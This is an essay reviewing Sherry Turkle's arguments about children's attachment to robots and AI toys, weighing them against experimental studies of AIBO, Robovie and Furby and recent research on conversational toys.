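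Turkle expects harm because robots require too little of people. In *Diary*, she quotes a woman who thought AIBO better than a real dog because it wouldn't betray its owner or die suddenly. In a passage about Cog that SuperSummary quotes, Turkle calls this kind of attachment "love safe from rejection" and says it does not teach people how to be with other people. She later wrote, in an article quoted in MetaFilter's *Why these friendly robots can't be good friends to our kids* (2017), that such machines may get in the way of children's capacity for empathy. But Estelle and Jonathan did not find Kismet's affection safe from rejection. Turkle worries both that robots will hurt children's feelings and that they never will, and each worry needs its own evidence.

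### Replies from Chung and Slee

Chung disputes the claim that the machine feels nothing. He told Radiolab that Furby remembers events and that they change its later behavior. He also said that when Furby is held upside down and says "Me scared," it has a very simple version of fear. Jad Abumrad, one of the presenters, objected that pain and the need to stay alive drive living things. "I can code that," Chung said. He thinks that human biology is also code, only far denser, and that Furby is alive at its own level.

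Turkle answers on the same program that there is "nobody home". She says that simulated thinking is thinking, but that simulated feeling is not feeling and simulated love is never love. She doesn't explain why a simulation of thinking should count when a simulation of feeling does not. Still, even if feeling is a matter of complexity, as Chung argues, Furby has only a few motors and about a hundred words, and may be far too simple to feel anything.

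Turkle leaves open whether robots could one day deserve the emotions they arouse. She also has an objection that doesn't depend on whether they feel. She told Jenkins that a conversation with a robot about love, children or "the arc of a life" has no meaning for her, because the robot has not lived through them.

Slee (2012), in *Alone Together II*, objects that much human comfort is inauthentic too. A cashier may say "Have a nice day" because the company requires it, and call-center staff follow scripts. He was also struck by a story Turkle heard in Japan in the early 1990s about busy adults who hired actors to visit their aging parents. In Slee's retelling, the parents knew the visitors were actors and enjoyed the visits anyway, which suggests that people can perform care without deceiving anyone.

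Turkle replies that a nurse who holds a patient's hand by rote could still come to care about the patient, while a robot could not. She cites Richard, a former colleague whom a car accident had left severely disabled. One nurse or aide had pulled him by the hair, and another had dragged him by his tubes. He granted that a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the cruel person, who "had a story" that he could find out about. Few patients would want their care planned around that preference.

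Slee's better point is that talking helps even when the listener doesn't understand a word, which he calls unburdening. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote a love letter to his wife sixteen months after she died. People confide in diaries and dogs. One teaching assistant made students put their questions to a teddy bear first, and a surprising number then no longer needed to ask. Slee quotes Turkle's worry that "Venting feelings comes to feel like sharing them." That worry is more serious for robots than for diaries, because a diary doesn't respond. Slee largely agrees with her about robots, partly because he expects companies to build them with aims of their own, such as keeping old people occupied.

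Some people do get comfort from a machine. Freedom Baird, who had studied at MIT's Media Lab, told Radiolab that she and her husband gave a Furby to his grandmother, who had Alzheimer's disease. The grandmother kissed it every day, and her lipstick covered its beak. Baird called a relationship with a Furby thin but thought this one was "just right" for what the grandmother could manage.

In *Alone Together*, Turkle reports seeing such comfort too when she took the robot seal Paro into nursing homes. But she distinguishes taking care of someone, which a machine can do, from caring about them, which it can't. She thinks people with dementia, who are often frightened, may need human attention more than anyone. She also rejects the premise that nobody else is available, arguing that a shortage of people to look after the young and the old results from choices about time and money. Children asked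 her, "Don't we have people for these jobs?" Given the choice, most of the nursing-home residents preferred talking to one of her researchers over spending time with a robot.

This last argument is her most persuasive, and it doesn't depend on her definition of a relationship. Even a robot that was pleasant, harmless company could leave a child worse off if it made adults feel free to spend less time with the child. But the argument applies only when a robot replaces a person, not when a Furby replaces a doll.

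## Tests by other researchers and the arrival of AI toys, 2003 to 2026

Turkle's robot studies had no comparison toy, so they can't show whether a child who says that a Furby loves her would say the same of a teddy bear. While Turkle's team was taking AIBO into schools, psychologists at the University of Washington were comparing the same robot with a stuffed dog.

### A robot dog, a stuffed dog and a live one

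In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues tested 80 children in 2001 and 2002, half of them around three and a half years old and half around five and a half. Each child played with both AIBO and a plush dog of about the same size and color in an individual session of about 45 minutes. The researchers varied which dog came first. All the children answered five questions about whether each dog was alive or could die. Half also answered questions about biology and mental states, such as whether the dog could feel happy. The other half answered questions about friendship and moral standing, such as whether it was OK to hit the dog.

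The children gave almost the same answers about both dogs. Averaged over the questions of each kind, 25 percent treated AIBO as alive and 20 percent treated the plush dog as alive. The figures for AIBO and the plush dog were 66 and 64 percent for mental states, 76 and 82 percent for friendship, and 63 and 67 percent for moral standing. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on interviews alone, because a preschooler who says that a robot can feel happy may say the same about a stuffed toy.

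The children's behavior was another matter. The researchers coded more than 2,300 actions from the videos:

| What the children did | With AIBO | With the plush dog |
|---|---|---|
| Explored it | 221 | 150 |
| Startled or backed away | 143 | 1 |
| Showed affection | 294 | 310 |
| Handled it roughly or threw it | 39 | 184 |
| Made it move or "speak" | 20 | 207 |
| Acted as if it would respond | 683 (668 elsewhere in the paper) | 180 |

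All the differences except the one in affection were statistically significant. Children hopped the plush dog toward a toy it was supposed to fetch, but they put a ball in front of AIBO and told it to kick. This contrast is close to Turkle's distinction between projection and engagement, and it supports the distinction better than anything in her own fieldwork because the same children met both dogs on the same day. Part of the difference is mechanical, since a plush dog can't fetch unless a child moves it. Kahn and colleagues also take the flinching as evidence that children thought AIBO might be a threat, but people also flinch at sudden noises or movements from machines they know are harmless, such as toasters.

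The affection figures are awkward for Turkle. Although AIBO responded to children, they hugged and kissed it no more than a plush dog, at least at a first meeting. They did show their affection differently. According to the University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002), children cuddled stuffed animals but also squished them and sat on them, while they stroked AIBO's back and petted it behind the ears, much as they would a real dog.

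In *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, Melson, Kahn and colleagues gave 72 children aged 7 to 15 time with the robot dog AIBO and with a live Australian Shepherd. More children attributed mental states, sociability and moral standing to the live dog, and the children spent more time touching it and staying within reach of it. But over 60 percent attributed each of these qualities to AIBO too. Jarrett (2009), in *What do children make of robot dogs?*, adds that the children clearly saw the real dog as more alive, yet more than 80 percent spoke to the robot and gave it commands as often as they did the dog. Nearly half gently petted the robot's hard body at least once. Older children tended to find the robot less real.

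The children's moral answers are the hardest to interpret. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) report in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* that 86 percent of the children in this experiment attributed moral standing to the live dog and 76 percent to AIBO. They question their own group's measure because two of the five questions asked whether it was OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it, and a child might say no to that about any expensive computer. In online AIBO forums, where members were presumably adults and wrote without an interviewer, 60 percent of postings attributed mental states to AIBO but only 12 percent attributed any moral standing to it.

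### Robovie and the closet

The 2012 experiment was designed to avoid this problem. Ninety children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot from a Japanese laboratory. Robovie shook hands, showed the child an aquarium, complimented the child's shoes but got the color wrong, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. Then a second experimenter interrupted the game and sent Robovie to the closet. The robot said that this was unfair, that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared of the dark. Each child then had a 50-minute interview.

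Kahn and colleagues kept the different judgments apart, which makes this the most useful of the experiments for testing "alive enough":

- **Alive:** 14 percent said Robovie was a living being and 48 percent said it was not. The other 38 percent wouldn't choose, and one of them called it "half living, half not".
- **Feelings:** 60 percent said it had feelings, and 77 percent said it could be their friend.
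- **Moral standing:** 54 percent said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet. For a person the figure was 98 percent, and for a broom it was zero.
- **Treatment:** 94 percent hugged the robot when it asked. Of the 58 percent who didn't correct its mistake about their shoes, more than a third said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward.

More than five times as many children would accept Robovie as a friend as would call it alive, which closely fits Turkle's phrase "alive enough". The percentage of children in the large in-between group also indicates how many saw the robot as what she called "sort of alive".

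Their moral concern was narrower than the 54 percent suggests. To pass a stricter test, a child also had to say the closet would be wrong even in a country where everyone did it, and justify this by fairness or harm. Only 31 percent passed for Robovie, against 74 percent for a person. Just 11 percent said that nobody could sell Robovie, so most of those who objected to the closet didn't object to selling the robot. While Robovie was pleading, the researchers recorded verbal responses from only about 4 percent of the children, and some of these were exclamations like "Woah!" The children objected much more strongly in the interview than they did during that scene, but their silence doesn't prove indifference, because children don't often contradict a strange adult in a laboratory.

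The figure for feelings also needs qualifying, because Robovie had just said its feelings were hurt and a hidden person was operating it. When the interviewer mentioned another child who suspected that someone was controlling the robot, 81 percent disagreed. The experiment therefore measured how children respond to a robot that insists it has an inner life and converses about as well as a human operator can make it, which no toy could do unaided in 2012.

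Seventy percent of the 12-year-olds said that Robovie had feelings, a slightly higher share than among the 9-year-olds. The figure dropped only at 15, to 43 percent. Piaget's stages would suggest a different pattern.

### Holding a Furby upside down

As a graduate student, Freedom Baird carried a Furby around for ten weeks. When it was upside down, its frightened cries made her uncomfortable enough to turn it upright. She proposed testing children without interviews, by timing how long they would hold a Barbie, a gerbil and a Furby upside down. She called this an emotional Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging machines by their conversation.

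Radiolab tried the test in 2011 with six children and a hamster in place of the gerbil. The children held the Barbie for about five minutes and stopped because their arms were tired. They held the hamster for eight seconds on average and the Furby for about a minute. The presenters concluded that the children treated the Furby more like the rodent than like the doll. That is right if the times are compared by difference in seconds, but by ratio the Furby was slightly closer to the doll. The children held it about seven and a half times as long as the hamster and a fifth as long as the Barbie.

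This was a demonstration rather than an experiment. Six children took part in front of one another and a microphone, always in the order Barbie, hamster, Furby. They reached the Furby just after a distressing few seconds with a squirming animal, when some of them had been shouting at each other to stop. The Furby's noise is also a problem. Luisa asked hers to be quiet, turned it over and said that was better, so she may have turned it over partly to silence it. A proper experiment would vary the order, test each child alone and include a silent Furby and a crying doll.

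Luisa, one of the children, said she hadn't wanted the Furby to be scared and that she felt guilty, even though "it's a toy and all that". When asked whether it was scared the way she had once been, she said yes, then no, then yes, then that she wasn't sure. Another child, Daryl, described having two thoughts at once.

### Whether the children are pretending

Gopnik's doubt about the Furby study, that children treat practically anything as alive when they pretend, applies to all of this work. The psychologist Herbert Clark raised a similar doubt in a 2008 lecture that Kahn and colleagues discuss. People get deeply involved with characters in a play without mistaking them for real people, and Clark thought robots set up the same kind of pretend space. Turkle had taken the opposite view in 2006, writing that little of this involvement with robots seems to be felt "as if".

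Kahn and colleagues answer that the children kept to their views for more than an hour, even when challenged, and that their behavior matched their answers. Neither point is decisive, because children can keep up a game for an hour, and an interviewer who seriously asks whether Robovie can be sad is arguably helping them do it.

Rachel Severson, one of the Robovie researchers, gave their better reply in her 2010 dissertation. She questioned 7- and 10-year-olds about Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and about other things, including a stuffed animal and a computer. Whenever a child said that one of them could feel, for example, she asked whether the child had to pretend that. Children said they were pretending about the stuffed animal, but those who attributed social and moral qualities to Pleo said they weren't.

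Children may not be perfect judges of their own pretending, but the same question revealed it in one case and not in the other. The preschoolers' identical answers about AIBO and the plush dog could therefore have been make-believe for the plush dog and sincere for AIBO. This is a guess, because Severson's children were older, but it fits the difference in behavior and what Melanie told Turkle, that she was aware of pretending with her other dolls.

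### Comparing children twenty years apart

The design of Turkle's historical comparison is a bigger problem for her argument than the possibility that the children were pretending. Between about 1980 and 2000, the toys and the interview questions both changed, and the later children had grown up with computers. Any of these differences could explain why children went from arguing about what Merlin knew to talking about what Furby felt.

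In the preschool experiment, about two-thirds of the answers to questions about a plush dog's mental states were yes. Asking children about emotions may therefore have prompted some of their emotional talk around 2000.

Turkle's earlier and later groups covered different ages, and even small age differences could distort a comparison between them. In *Between living and nonliving*, Kim, Yi and Lee (2019) showed videos of humanoid robots to 120 children aged three to five and found that four-year-olds still considered whether the robot could move around, as Piaget's children had. *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* describes an experiment with robot animals, some of which responded to the child while others moved and made sounds regardless. Younger preschoolers more often called the unresponsive robots alive, while older ones more often chose the responsive robots, which suggests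 that two years of age can reverse the answer.

The cleanest test would be to give a Merlin and a Furby to children of the same age today and ask them the same questions about both. Talking AI toys allow a rougher check. If children argue about knowledge again when they play with toys that seem to know a great deal, the toy probably matters more than the generation.

### Talking toys in 2025 and 2026

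In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Grem, Grok and Gabbo, three soft toys from the company Curio that hold conversations using large language models. Joon set Grok harder and harder sums and cheered when it failed to understand one. Logan found it weird for "a stuffie" to know 12 times 12. Elias told a toy he was smarter than it was, and the children dismissed it as fake.

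The children also tried to get to know the toys as they would a new classmate, asking about birthdays, favorite colors and friends. Ivy hugged hers when it told her its favorite number. She was disappointed that it had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time.

The children did little to nurture the toys, and they turned to discipline when the toys failed. The toys often kept talking when told to stop, because only the phrase "go to sleep" worked. They also steered children to a phone app, which two boys called advertising. Joon drew Grok in the water as a punishment for not listening, much as Robert had thrown Merlin into the sand. In response to a comic strip in which a toy had given away a secret, Elias drew himself throwing the toy in the trash, and Ivy wanted an apology.

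Eight children from a standing design group, used to working with adult researchers, can't represent children in general, and two sessions are too short for much attachment to form. For *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues worked with a larger group of 76 children aged 7 to 9 at five elementary schools. Over two weeks, the children brought in their own toys and designed talking versions of them on a screen, choosing each toy's job, personality and rules. Of the 71 whose toys the researchers could classify, 29 wanted a helper or protector and 16 wanted a companion that would cheer people up or calm them down. Two-thirds described the toy as kind, friendly or something similar, and few mentioned intelligence.

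Many of these children wanted the toy to look after people, the reverse of Turkle's account of nurturance, in which Tamagotchi owners looked after the toy. There were exceptions, such as a baby doll whose job was to "play, cry, and be cute". Children designing a toy for a school workshop may also think of useful jobs because a worksheet requires one.

When the children talked to their creations, they put more effort into testing them than befriending them. Xiao and colleagues counted 1,541 messages that probed the toy. About a third concerned its identity and another third its knowledge. Only 4 percent concerned its relationship with the child, but 24 of the 68 children in the logs sent at least one such message, such as "Do you like me?" or "Do you trust me?" The lessons increased the share of messages about knowledge, because teachers ran an "AI Mistake Detectives" activity and could make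 the toys give wrong answers for the children to catch.

Neither team asked Turkle's question about whether the toys were alive, so it is unclear whether these children would have called them "sort of alive". Older research on voice assistants suggests they might have. Dangol and colleagues cite findings that children credit Amazon's Alexa with emotions and intentions and sometimes describe such devices as part of the family. The title of one 2023 study they cite, by Valentina Andries and Judy Robertson, begins "Alexa doesn't have that many feelings", which is a similar halfway answer.

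### Turkle's warning about chatbots and the case for benefits

Turkle now warns mainly about chatbots. In *Artificial Intimacy*, a September 2026 episode of the podcast *Screen Deep* about her book of the same name, she discusses how chatbots' "pretend empathy" affects children's understanding of real empathy. According to the episode's summary, she argues that constantly supportive machines make it harder to have real relationships, which involve conflict and other people's points of view, and that companies profit from deepening attachment to them. She allows that a chatbot therapist may give short-term support, but not the care a human therapist gives.

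Children grew attached to Furbies by caring for them, whereas a chatbot appeals to them by being always available and requires no care. The Curio toys fit this newer pattern well. When children mocked one by asking whether it had chocolate on its face, it answered "my favorite candy is you." Dangol and colleagues worry that such constant warmth from a huggable toy can make an attachment feel mutual when it isn't. They also worry that children learn nothing about limits from a toy that never objects to insults.

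Dangol and colleagues ask whether toys might set boundaries or signal discomfort. But when Robovie did this, most of the children came away believing it had feelings. Kahn and colleagues recognized this dilemma in 2012 and had no easy answer. A robot that accepts any treatment may teach children to treat others as objects, while one that protests appears to have feelings it doesn't have.

Dana Suskind, a pediatric surgeon at the University of Chicago, shares much of Turkle's concern but sees more to gain. In NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026), she grants that AI could tutor some children and save parents time, but she fears it will replace the back-and-forth with adults that young brains need. She draws on the psychologist Patricia Kuhl's "social gate" hypothesis, that social interaction primes children to learn. This would explain why babies pick up language much better from a live person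 than from a screen. Suskind thinks AI can open this gate, which earlier technology could not do. If so, a toy responsive enough to teach well could also be a plausible substitute for a parent.

Roboticists at the MIT Media Lab have some evidence for the claim about teaching. Their fluffy robot Tega played language games with 49 young children once a week for eight weeks, and those who felt closer to it did better on vocabulary and story recall. Children who are good with words may also find it easier to bond with a talking robot, so the closeness need not have caused the learning. When the team asked the children to arrange pictures on a line from a human adult to a table, the children often put Tega between a computer and a cat. They felt about as close to it as to their pets and favorite toys, but less close than to their friends and parents.
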